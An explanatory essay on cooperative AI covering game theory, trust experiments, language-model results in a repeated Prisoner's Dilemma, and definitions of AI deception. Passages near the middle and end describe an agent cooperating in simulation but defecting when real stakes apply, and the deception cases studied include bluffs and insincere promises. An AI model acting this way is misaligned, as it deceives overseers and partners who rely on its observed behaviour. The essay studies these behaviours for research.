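# Trust, deception and commitment in cooperative AI, and why test beds for them are hard to build

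## What changes for cooperative AI when interests conflict

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies joint gains, meaning outcomes that leave several agents better off than if each had acted alone. The agents may be people, machines or organisations. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and set out its agenda. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then based at the University of Oxford, and his co-authors worked at DeepMind. According to a summary on GovAI's website, the paper led to a $15 million foundation for work on these problems.

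In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car in heavy traffic needs to cross several lanes. Another driver will make room only if the car then moves on instead of staying in the lane it has just entered. Both gain if traffic flows, but each also gains by getting ahead of the other.

Game theorists sort such situations by how far the parties' interests agree. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's, as when two people carry a table through a door. Under pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. In mixed-motive settings, interests partly agree and partly conflict. If two players have two options each, and only the ranking of the outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count is weak evidence of how often each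 kind of game occurs in life, and they state only a belief that pure conflict is rare.

Machine learning nevertheless built its reputation on games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, chess, go and two-player poker. These games are easier to analyse because the strategy that guards best against the worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. They also produce a clear winner. Dafoe and colleagues, using keywords as a rough guide to topic, estimated that 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

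### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small model of mixed motives. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row gets one point more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for Column, so two players who each maximize their own score end at (0, 0), although both would prefer (2, 2).

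Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. When both players defect, each gets 0, and a player who switches alone to cooperation drops to −1. When both cooperate, each gets 2, but a player who switches alone to defection rises to 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round.

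A player here has two separate motives to defect. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) calls them greed, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator (3 − 2 = 1), and fear, the loss avoided by not cooperating with a defector (0 − (−1) = 1). Other games contain only one of them. In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the motive is greed. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, the motive is fear. A hunter gains nothing by abandoning a reliable partner, but may still go for the hare in case the partner does not turn up.

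### Agents, policies and partially observable games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is over after one choice. Most research on learning systems uses longer games, and needs a more general model.

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and picks actions. Its policy is the rule, often partly random, by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to make higher rewards more likely. This is harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's surroundings include the others, whose policies also change during training. A response that worked earlier in training may therefore stop working.

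The usual model for several agents is the partially observable stochastic game. *Environment Design for Cooperative AI* (Amo, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, lists its elements. An example would be two delivery robots from rival firms that share a narrow warehouse aisle.

- The set of agents, numbered 1 to N. Here N = 2.
- The state space S, the set of all full descriptions of the environment at one moment. One state fixes where both robots stand, what they carry and which orders are open.
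- A set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, such as moving forward, waiting or lifting a shelf. The choices of all agents at one step make up the joint action.
- The transition function P, which takes the current state and the joint action and returns a probability for each possible next state. Chance may enter if both robots head for the same cell and a random one gets through, which is the collision rule in Amo's own environments.
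- A set of observations Oᵢ for each agent. A robot may see the nearby cells and nothing of the other firm's orders. Baumann's version of the model adds an observation function, which fixes what each player sees in each state.
- A reward function Rᵢ for each agent, which turns a state, a joint action and the state that follows into a number. Each robot earns a point for its own firm's deliveries.

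An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, three rounds of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma give each player a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42. In this setting, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each agent's policy gives it the highest expected return, given the other agents' policies. The one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is the special case with two agents, a single state and a single step.

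The model represents conflict of interest only through the index on Rᵢ, which allows each agent to have a different reward function. If all agents have the same reward function, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and the agents form a team. They may still see different things and misjudge each other's next move, but they cannot disagree about which outcome is better.

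### Four capabilities and three problems

Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that cooperation requires into four groups. Understanding means taking proper account of other agents' likely behaviour, beliefs and preferences, and of the consequences of one's own actions. Communication means sharing information, including building a common language. Commitment is the ability to make promises and threats that others can rely on. Institutions are the rules, norms and conventions around the agents, from which side of the road people drive on to courts.

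Small games show why the paper needs more than one heading. If the only obstacle is that Row does not know what Column prefers, understanding Column's preferences removes it. In the Stag Hunt, both players may know all the payoffs and still fail to hunt stag together, because hunting hares is also an equilibrium. Announcing "stag" can solve this problem. Talk is less effective in Chicken, because each driver gains by declaring that he will go straight and pretending not to hear the other say the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players already know everything relevant, and a promise to cooperate changes nothing unless something makes it binding.

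According to the paper's introduction, much research will concern pure common interest and will need to be complemented by research on mixed-motive settings, "where problems of trust, deception, and commitment arise". Trust here means making oneself open to exploitation because one expects the other party not to take advantage. Deception means causing another agent to hold a false belief in order to gain by it, and a commitment is a promise or threat that the other side has reason to believe. The body of the paper covers deception under communication, commitment under its own heading, and trust under institutions, alongside reputation systems.

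These are requirements only in a loose sense. The paper names difficulties that an agent must be able to handle to secure joint gains with partners whose interests differ from its own. It contains no formal checklist, threshold or test for certifying that an agent can trust well or resist deception, so anyone who builds a test bed has to supply those.

Dafoe and colleagues cite political scientists who argue that rational parties fail to cooperate only if they lack information or cannot commit themselves. This is a theoretical reason to take both deception and commitment problems seriously, since deception makes information less reliable and commitment problems remain even when information is perfect. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the two problems are often hard to separate in practice.

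Baumann adds bargaining, coalitions and norms to the things that mixed interests bring about, and emphasizes a difficulty that does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, everybody can see which outcome is the cooperative one. When two parties must divide a surplus, there may be many cooperative outcomes, and honest parties with different ideas of fairness can each mistake the other's offer for an attempt at exploitation. Later work also complicates the idea that more of each capability is better. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the ability to commit as something that can both prevent and cause harm.

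### Four demands on a training environment

An agent that learns from reward learns only what its environment rewards. Dafoe and colleagues therefore ask for training environments in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". The announcement of a related workshop three months earlier gave the same list without "measurable". Dafoe and colleagues do not explain the four criteria, but each rules out a recognisable kind of bad environment.

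The capability being tested must be crucial to success, meaning that an agent without it does worse. If a robot can earn its full reward in an empty corner of the warehouse, its score doesn't measure how it deals with others. The game must also be non-trivial, meaning that a fixed habit can't solve it. If cooperation were the best move against every partner, an agent could always cooperate without judging whom it was facing.

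Designing an environment in which agents can learn to cooperate is harder than it looks. Amo built a grid-world game in which three agents place towers that shoot at ghosts on a path, and he worked out an arrangement of towers that stops every ghost. After 15 million steps of training, every algorithm he tried, including the widely used MAPPO, still had a negative average score. The agents had learned to put towers near the start of the path, where the reward came soonest. Amo suspects that the algorithms failed at credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action caused a later reward. The result shows that agents can fail to learn a game even when its designer knows a solution and the agents are all on the same team, with no partner who might cheat. The game may still be learnable, since Amo ran the algorithms on default settings and far stronger agents have appeared since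 2023.

The choice of test scenarios can erase a measured difference between algorithms, even when the measure is as simple as a win rate. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed published results on 14 maps of a StarCraft combat game, a popular test bed for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Over the full set of 14, the algorithm QMIX beat an older one, VDN. Over six of the maps, a selection typical of the literature in size and difficulty, the two performed equally well. Trustworthiness is harder to pin down than a win rate, so measuring it will take much more care.

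### Why the usual environments left the problems out

The simplest way to make agents cooperate is to give them all the same reward. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above receives the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, one-sided defection gives each 2, and mutual defection gives each 0. Cooperating then yields 4 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is always the best policy. Baumann notes that any game becomes fully cooperative if every player receives the others' rewards on top of its own.

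The problems of trust, deception and commitment disappear along with the dilemma. Nobody can profit from a teammate's loss, so agents don't risk being exploited. One of the Multi-agent Particle Environments (MPE), a set of small tasks that take little compute, has a speaker who knows the target and a listener who must reach it. Because they share a reward, a speaker who misleads the listener lowers its own reward too. Promises need no enforcement either, since no one gains by breaking them. When soldiers must all fire at the same enemy, one who fires elsewhere gains nothing and has made a mistake, although Amo describes the task as depending on commitment. Agents still have to coordinate, which can be very hard. Each must rely on its teammates' competence but need not worry about their motives.

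Most of the popular environments around 2020 were of this kind. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the combat game mentioned above, a team of trained units fights a team run by the computer. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) compares SMAC's standing to that of the Atari games in single-agent research. In Overcooked, agents prepare and serve soup together.

Even within team games, researchers relied on a narrow set of test environments. Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and found SMAC in 37 of them and MPE in 33. Many papers used a single environment. Amo, citing this survey, reports that over 60% of its 2021 papers used only one of two environments. He does not name the two, but judging by the counts they are probably SMAC and MPE. By 2021 the best algorithms won close to 100% of battles on most of the popular SMAC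 maps, which made Gorsane and colleagues wonder how far the field had fitted its algorithms to one benchmark.

The survey included only papers on shared-reward problems, a stated limitation, so it cannot show how much mixed-motive work existed. The evidence for that is the judgement of people in the field. Baumann wrote in 2022 that most multi-agent work was fully cooperative, and listed exceptions such as a fruit-gathering game and the board game Diplomacy. Amo describes others, including Level-Based Foraging, where an agent must choose between waiting for a partner to help collect a large item and collecting a small one alone.

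Even when an environment gave agents separate rewards, the experiment could combine them. EPyMARL, the software framework that Amo used to compare algorithms, required him to add up all agents' rewards and return a single number. In one of his games, Dance Crew, five agents move on a grid, and at each step one of them may take the spotlight while the other four move in unison. The soloist then earns 5 and the others 2 each. If two agents take the spotlight at once, both lose 2 and the others lose 1 each. With individual rewards, agents would compete to be the soloist and could break promises to take turns. With the summed reward, a successful step is worth 13 whoever the soloist is. All but three of the algorithms reached the maximum score in at least one training run, and Amo left the version with individual rewards to future research.

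## Trust: accepting the risk of being exploited

Amo writes that Dance Crew "inherently embodies trust and commitment", because each dancer must believe that the others will move in step and give it a turn in the spotlight. By the earlier definition, this belief is trust only if the dancers also make themselves vulnerable to exploitation. In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers (2022) adopts a similar definition from 1998 and explains that cooperating partners might exploit each other by contributing less than their share or taking more than their share of the rewards.

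In this sense, an agent trusts another party when it acts on a prediction of that party's behaviour in a way that leaves it worse off if the other party takes advantage. A driver who brakes because they are certain that another car will cut in is also acting on a prediction, but is doing the opposite of trusting the other car. People also speak of trusting a rope, as Kuipers notes, but a rope gains nothing by failing.

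Coordination also involves relying on a partner, but only on its competence, not its motives. Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted, so an agent can trust a cheat or refuse to trust an honest partner. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures a language model's trustworthiness by how far it repays trust. The paper warns against maximizing people's trust in such models, since people may then rely on them too much. The aim is to trust a partner as much as its conduct warrants.

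Kuipers also sets aside coerced cooperation. If a credible threat of punishment removes the risk of exploitation, the parties can cooperate without trusting each other.

### The investment game

The standard laboratory measure of trust comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers each receive $10. The first may send any part of hers to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second then decides how much to return. EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the example of a first player who sends all $10, which leaves her with nothing and the second player with $40. If he returns between $10 and $30, both end up with at least the $10 they started with.

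A second player who cares only about money returns nothing, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing. The design removes the usual reasons to do otherwise, since the players are anonymous even to the experimenters, interact only once, and cannot sign contracts or punish each other.

According to EconPort's summary of *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players still sent money, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, first players got back about 50 cents less than they sent.

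That small loss matters for the definition of trust because some of the money may be sent out of generosity. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf and colleagues (2006) point out that many later experiments also found a loss, so if people saw the game purely as an investment under uncertainty, they would keep making bad investments. To separate generosity from trust, researchers compare the investment game with a dictator game, in which the second player can't return anything, so whatever people send there cannot be trust.

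Trust and trustworthiness also respond to different things. In a second treatment, 28 new first players and their partners read a summary of how the earlier pairs had behaved. The average amount sent rose only from $5.16 to $5.36, but first players gained an average of $1.10 instead of losing 50 cents. The evidence for higher repayments is weak, since the difference was significant only at the 10% level. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent depended on whether they faced a simulated counterpart, and trustworthiness depended on how much the experimenter multiplied the money. Designers who pair people with programs should therefore expect those people to behave differently than they would with other people.

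Researchers now also run the game with language models. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust, compares "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions of its models. After ten exchanges in which the partner had reciprocated, the antisocial versions sent $7.30 to a generic person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial versions sent about $8.60 to either. The amount therefore depended on how the partner was described as well as on what the partner had done.

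After three exploitative exchanges, both versions of the models sent nothing, but after ten, the prosocial versions sent $4.30. More evidence of cheating should not make a partner look safer, so trust is a poor explanation for the $4.30. The prosocial versions also gave more, on average, to AI-assistant users in the dictator variant, which suggests that they send some of the money out of generosity.

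*Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* describes a simpler version of the trust game, in which each side has only two choices. The investor can split $10 evenly, for $5 each, or let the trustee choose between $15 each and a split of $2 for the investor and $28 for himself. If the investor thinks the trustee will reciprocate with probability q, the expected payoff from trusting is 15q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 13q dollars. This exceeds the guaranteed $5 when q is above 3/13, or about 23%, so an investor who only wants money should trust above that figure and refuse below it.

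### Two thresholds in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no such threshold exists. Defection scores one point more whatever the partner does, so no belief about the partner makes cooperation the better choice. Cooperation can become the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ and otherwise ends, which gives an expected length of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. The ending is random because, if both players knew which round was the last, they could defect in it without fear of retaliation. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

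Suppose first that a player knows its partner plays grim trigger, which means the partner cooperates until the player defects and always defects after that. The player can compare two plans using the payoffs from the previous section.

- Cooperating throughout earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).
- Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round. After that the partner always defects, the best reply is to defect too, and every later round is worth 0. The total is 3.
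- Cooperation is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3δ, so δ ≥ 1/3.

Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the answer, because the players face the same prospects in every round they reach. The threshold is low, at an expected length of one and a half rounds. But a player who is certain of this partner's strategy hardly needs trust, because the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation the profitable choice and the partner will not defect first.

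Now suppose the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise defects in every round. The player cannot tell which strategy the partner is using until the first round is over.

- A player who opens with cooperation, and goes on only if the partner cooperated too, earns 2/(1 − δ) against grim trigger. Against the constant defector it loses 1 in the first round and then gets 0. The expected total is 2p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p).
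- Constant defection earns 3 against grim trigger and 0 against the defector, an expected total of 3p.
- Opening with cooperation is at least as good if 2p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p) ≥ 3p. Collecting the terms in p gives 2p/(1 − δ) − 2p ≥ 1. Since 1/(1 − δ) − 1 = δ/(1 − δ), this is 2pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/1 = 1/2. With p = 1/2, cooperation earns ½ × 4 − ½ = 1.5 and defection earns 3 × ½ = 1.5. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.1/1.8 = 1/18. With p = 1/18, cooperation earns 20/18 − 17/18 = 3/18 and defection earns 3 × 1/18 = 3/18.

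| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Smallest p at which opening with cooperation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1/18 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1/38 |

In a long game, then, a player should risk cooperating first even if it thinks the partner is very probably a cheat, because it can lose only one point, while the possible gain grows with every further round. The threshold would be higher against a cheat who cooperated for a while before defecting, since the first round would reveal less.

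The formula also shows that when both sides move at once, trust can make a difference only if the environment allows repeated play. With δ = 0, opening with cooperation earns 3p − 1 and defecting earns 3p, so cooperation earns one point less for every p. In the investment game, a single round is enough, because the second player sees the first player's choice before acting and may be someone who reciprocates.

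The environment must also contain partners of different types, and the agent must be unsure which type it has met, because otherwise one fixed way of behaving is enough.

Finally, the agent must have something to lose. Suppose the payoff from cooperating with a defector were 0 instead of −1. The condition would become 2p/(1 − δ) ≥ 3p. The p cancels, leaving the first threshold, δ ≥ 1/3. Above it, opening with cooperation would be worthwhile however unlikely a decent partner was, so the agent would not need a belief about the partner.

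### Dance Crew: trust or coordination?

Dance Crew, as Amo ran it, has repeated play, with 100 steps per episode. It fails the other two tests because the reward is summed, so no type of partner could gain by cheating.

The agents did have to learn coordination, some of it subtle. If two dancers stand at the left edge of the grid and a third moves left, the step cannot succeed. One of the two could take the solo, but the other would have to move left with the rest and has no room. Most of the trained agents learned to keep one another away from the edges. Amo describes this as sympathy for others' limitations. It does require an agent to consider what its partners can do, but it doesn't expose the agent to exploitation.

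Agents trained with the algorithm COMA always moved in unison and never let anyone take the solo, so the group earned 5 points a step instead of 13. Although this looks like distrust, the agents probably failed to learn the better strategy, since they shared a reward and had no reason to suspect one another. Amo suggests that untuned settings may explain the weaker results.

Rewarding each dancer separately would bring back a conflict of interest, though a milder one than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dancer who takes the solo in the same step as another gets −2 instead of the 2 for following, so it has nothing to gain by cheating within a step. Cheating becomes attractive over several steps. Suppose A lets B go first, expecting to swap afterwards. If they swap, each gets 5 for the solo and 2 for following, or 7 over two steps. If B takes the solo again and A gives way, B gets 10 and A gets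 4.

A has lost 3 points compared with a fair swap. But if nobody had taken a solo, A would have earned only 1 point a step, or 2 in all. Being cheated is therefore still better than refusing to cooperate, which makes the game closer to Chicken. To test trust severely, a designer would have to change the payoffs so that a betrayed dancer ends up worse off than one who never offered to take turns.

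### Language models in a random-horizon game

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu et al., 2026) includes a test that supplies what Dance Crew lacks. It is called the Trust Game, but it is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a random ending and the same payoffs as above. Both players see the full history and choose simultaneously, without exchanging messages. Six language models played one another in a round-robin tournament: Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini-3-flash, GPT-5-mini, Kimi-k2, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-max. Stronger models have come out since. A model's score is its average payoff per round over all its matches, and two players who always cooperate score 2 each.

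| Player | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 1.867 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.836 |
| Grim trigger (fixed rule) | 1.811 |
| Tit-for-tat (fixed rule) | 1.782 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (lowest) | 1.648 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Only Qwen3-max and GPT-5-mini beat both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and Qwen3-max beat grim trigger by less than 0.06 points a round. Scores this close to 2 mean that both sides cooperated in most rounds, but they don't show whether a model cooperated because it had judged its partner well or because it usually cooperates. Yue and colleagues therefore also report how often each model defected right after its opponent had cooperated. Some models rarely did so, while others did so much more often.

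Ten sample matches between Gemini and DeepSeek, at δ = 0.8, show how much can depend on the first round. Gemini opened with cooperation in all ten. In five matches DeepSeek did the same, and both cooperated to the end. In the other five DeepSeek opened with defection, and the two never cooperated in the same round. Each model averaged about 0.3 points a round over those five matches, instead of the 2 that mutual cooperation earns. The threshold at δ = 0.8 is 1/8, and DeepSeek opened with cooperation half the time, so Gemini's first move was a reasonable risk. But the pair could not recover from a bad opening. In two of those matches, they swapped moves in the second round and then both defected until the game ended.

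Yue and colleagues also varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95. For most models the payoff peaked near 0.925, or about 13 expected rounds, and in longer games some models did better and others worse. The incentives alone would not predict this, because the confidence a player needs to make its first cooperative move keeps falling, from about 21% at δ = 0.70 to 4% at 0.925 and under 3% at 0.95. Yue and colleagues attribute the pattern to instability in longer matches. The sample suggests one way this could happen, since cooperation has more rounds in which to break down, and a pair that never repairs it loses more rounds afterwards.

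The prompt in the appendix states the rules, states that the model knows δ, and instructs it to maximize its expected payoff, but does not list the payoffs. A model given only this prompt would have had to guess them from its knowledge of similar games. The word "trust" in the prompt may also have influenced how the models played.

### Checking instead of trusting

Unlike with a human partner, someone may be able to run a copy of an AI agent to see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and keeps her money, so neither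 side earns anything.

Now Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do, after which she trusts it only if it is going to cooperate. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice simulated every time, Bobble would always cooperate. Alice would then do better to save the fee and trust blindly, but that would let Bobble gain by defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, both therefore randomize. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble is indifferent because it earns 25 by cooperating and 150 × 1/6 = 25 by defecting. It defects with probability 7/100, which makes Alice indifferent too. She earns 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 from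 blind trust and 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 from simulation. Both do better than if Alice had walked out.

Simulation replaces most of the trust, but one time in six Alice still trusts Bobble without checking, and she sometimes loses everything. A lower fee would make Bobble defect less often (only 2% of the time at $2,000), but it would not make Alice check more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result: in games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out without checking, also remains, so the players still have to reach the better one.

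In other games, simulation does harm. Suppose that two partners can build a business worth 100 to each, with the profits in an account behind a four-letter password that the second partner chooses. Guessing the password would give the first partner 200 and cost the second 10, but a wrong guess means prison, so the first partner doesn't try. If the first partner can easily simulate the second, the password is no longer secret. The second partner foresees the theft and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

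The result for Alice and Bobble also assumes that simulation reveals the AI's exact action, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so simulation shows only the probability of each action. In its example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 to Bob. Simulation costs $2,000.

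Bob no longer needs to offer a fully honest robot. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 thousand dollars to Alice, which is positive when q is above 83.3%. By the time she learns q, she has already paid for the simulation, so she will trust any robot above that threshold. Bob can therefore submit one that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Trusting it is worth only $200 to Alice, but the simulation costs her $2,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and in the only equilibrium, she again walks out.

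Cooperation can return if Alice can trust partially. Suppose she can also choose a safer arrangement, in which each side gains 10 if the robot cooperates and she loses 25 if it defects. Partial trust is then worth 35q − 25 to her. Full trust is better only if 120q − 100 exceeds 35q − 25, which requires q above 75/85, or about 88%. Bob gains more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep his robot above that level, and Alice now gains enough to cover the simulation fee. In equilibrium, Bob still sometimes submits a robot that always defects, but rarely if the fee is low.

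This works only if the robot cannot tell full trust from partial trust. The 2024 paper proves that showing probabilities alone never helps when the simulated player sees the other's move before acting. So it cannot help in the original investment game, where the second player knows how much the first sent.

Even a perfect simulation helps Alice only if it simulates the agent she will actually face. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and that firms may refuse to reveal it at all. The agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real interaction. Otherwise, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect when Alice's money is at stake. Kovařík and colleagues expect it to become harder to keep agents from telling the difference as AI systems grow more capable.

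## Deception: false beliefs, lies and broken announcements

An agent that cooperates in a simulation and defects when real money is at stake deceives whoever ran the simulation, because it causes a false belief about its conduct and benefits from that belief. Some conduct resembles deception but lacks one of these two elements. In the examples below, a delivery robot deals with a rival firm's robot in the shared warehouse.

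| Conduct | Example | Deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A robot with a faulty sensor reports that an aisle is free. | No. The false report serves no purpose. |
| Withholding | It knows that the aisle is blocked and doesn't mention it. | Not in itself. It can be if the robots normally report blocked aisles, because silence then suggests that the aisle is free. |
| Bluff | It heads for an aisle it doesn't need, so that the other robot avoids that aisle. | Yes, if it works, although the robot has said nothing false. |
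| Insincere promise | It promises to leave an aisle free while planning to use it. | Yes, if the other robot believes it. |
| Sincere promise, later broken | It promises to leave an aisle free, then gets an urgent order and uses it. | No. The promise matched the robot's plan at the time. |

Bluffing is hard to classify. A successful bluff in poker works by creating a false belief, but it exploits nobody's trust because players expect bluffs. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count the bluffs of the poker program Pluribus as deception, along with the feints of AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. In the play of Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, they also distinguish insincere promises from promises broken later.

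Most of these distinctions depend on what the robot believed or intended, and it is unclear whether a trained program believes or intends anything. Park and colleagues therefore call a system deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than accuracy. This requires only a regular pattern of misleading behaviour that is well explained by some other aim, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The definition is broad enough to cover chatbots that repeat common misconceptions from their training text, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, because these chatbots imitate text instead of pursuing accuracy. Repeating a misconception this way would count as an error in the table above.

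### A definition in terms of behaviour

Francis Ward and three co-authors proposed a narrower definition in 2023 that keeps belief and intention but infers both from behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it as follows.

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false.
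- An agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. Roughly, if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative.
- A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it.

The example is a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the army knows which. It either defends or retreats. The opponent sees the army's action and then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

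In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army gets 2 by defending, because the opponent holds back, and only 1 by retreating, because the opponent then attacks. The opponent is right not to attack a defending army, since nine out of ten armies are strong.

When the army is weak, all three conditions for deception hold. First, the opponent falsely believes that the army is strong, since it behaves as though it had seen a strong army and would have attacked had it seen a weak one. Second, the army intends to prevent the attack. If the opponent never attacked, a weak army would do better to behave honestly and retreat, getting 3 instead of 2. Third, the army does not believe that it is strong. By the behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is weak either, since it defends in both cases. The definition allows this because it requires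 only that the deceiver lack the false belief.

Because the army in the example always defends, the opponent learns nothing from seeing it defend and puts the chance of a strong army at 90%, as it would have anyway. The army withholds information without making the opponent's estimate any worse. This still counts as deception, because the definition requires T to hold a false belief but does not require S to have caused it. The definition therefore does not distinguish deception from bluffing or from some kinds of withholding.

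Researchers can run these tests on a small neural network that has learned to send misleading signals, even if nobody can show that it holds beliefs in any richer sense. They can give the receiver the true facts and see whether it acts differently. They can also change the facts that the network observes and see whether its signal changes. To test for intention, they can hold the receiver's action fixed and see whether the network still sends misleading signals rather than honest ones. This last test takes a lot of work because the definition concerns how an agent would adapt. A finished network does not adapt, so researchers would have to train it again in the altered game.

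The test of intention also separates deception from error. An untrained network that sends random signals is not deceiving, because its signals do not depend on what they achieve, even though it doesn't believe what it signals and may mislead a receiver who relies on the signals.

### Cheap talk

Economists usually model withholding and lying separately. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, in one type of model a sender can withhold information but not lie, because the information is verifiable. In the other, called cheap talk, messages are unverifiable and lying does not in itself make the sender worse off.

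Cheap talk can still be informative if nobody gains by lying. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University (Dean, 2017), gives the example of villagers who can succeed at a hunt only if all of them take part. Suppose there are two. Success is worth 1 to each, and each has a private cost of hunting that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.1.

Without communication, nobody hunts. If each villager expected the other to hunt with probability 0.9, each would hunt only if their own cost were below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. Each would then lower their expectation of the other to 0.82, which would make both less likely to hunt, and so on down to zero.

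Now both villagers first announce "yes" or "no". In one equilibrium, each says "yes" if their cost is at most 1, and they hunt if both have said "yes", which happens 83% of the time. A villager with a cost of 0.6 who falsely said "no" would lose a possible gain of 0.4. One with a cost of 1.05 would gain nothing by falsely saying "yes", because hunting would cost more than it brings.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the interests of sender and receiver differ. Suppose a contractor knows how many hours a repair needs, and the client considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The contractor sends a message, and the client then grants a number of hours. The client wants to grant exactly what the repair needs, while the contractor always wants 10 hours more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours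 granted and the hours it wants.

The contractor cannot credibly report the exact figure, because if the client believed exact figures, a contractor with a 40-hour repair would say 50. But two vague messages, "short" and "long", can be credible. Let x be the boundary between them.

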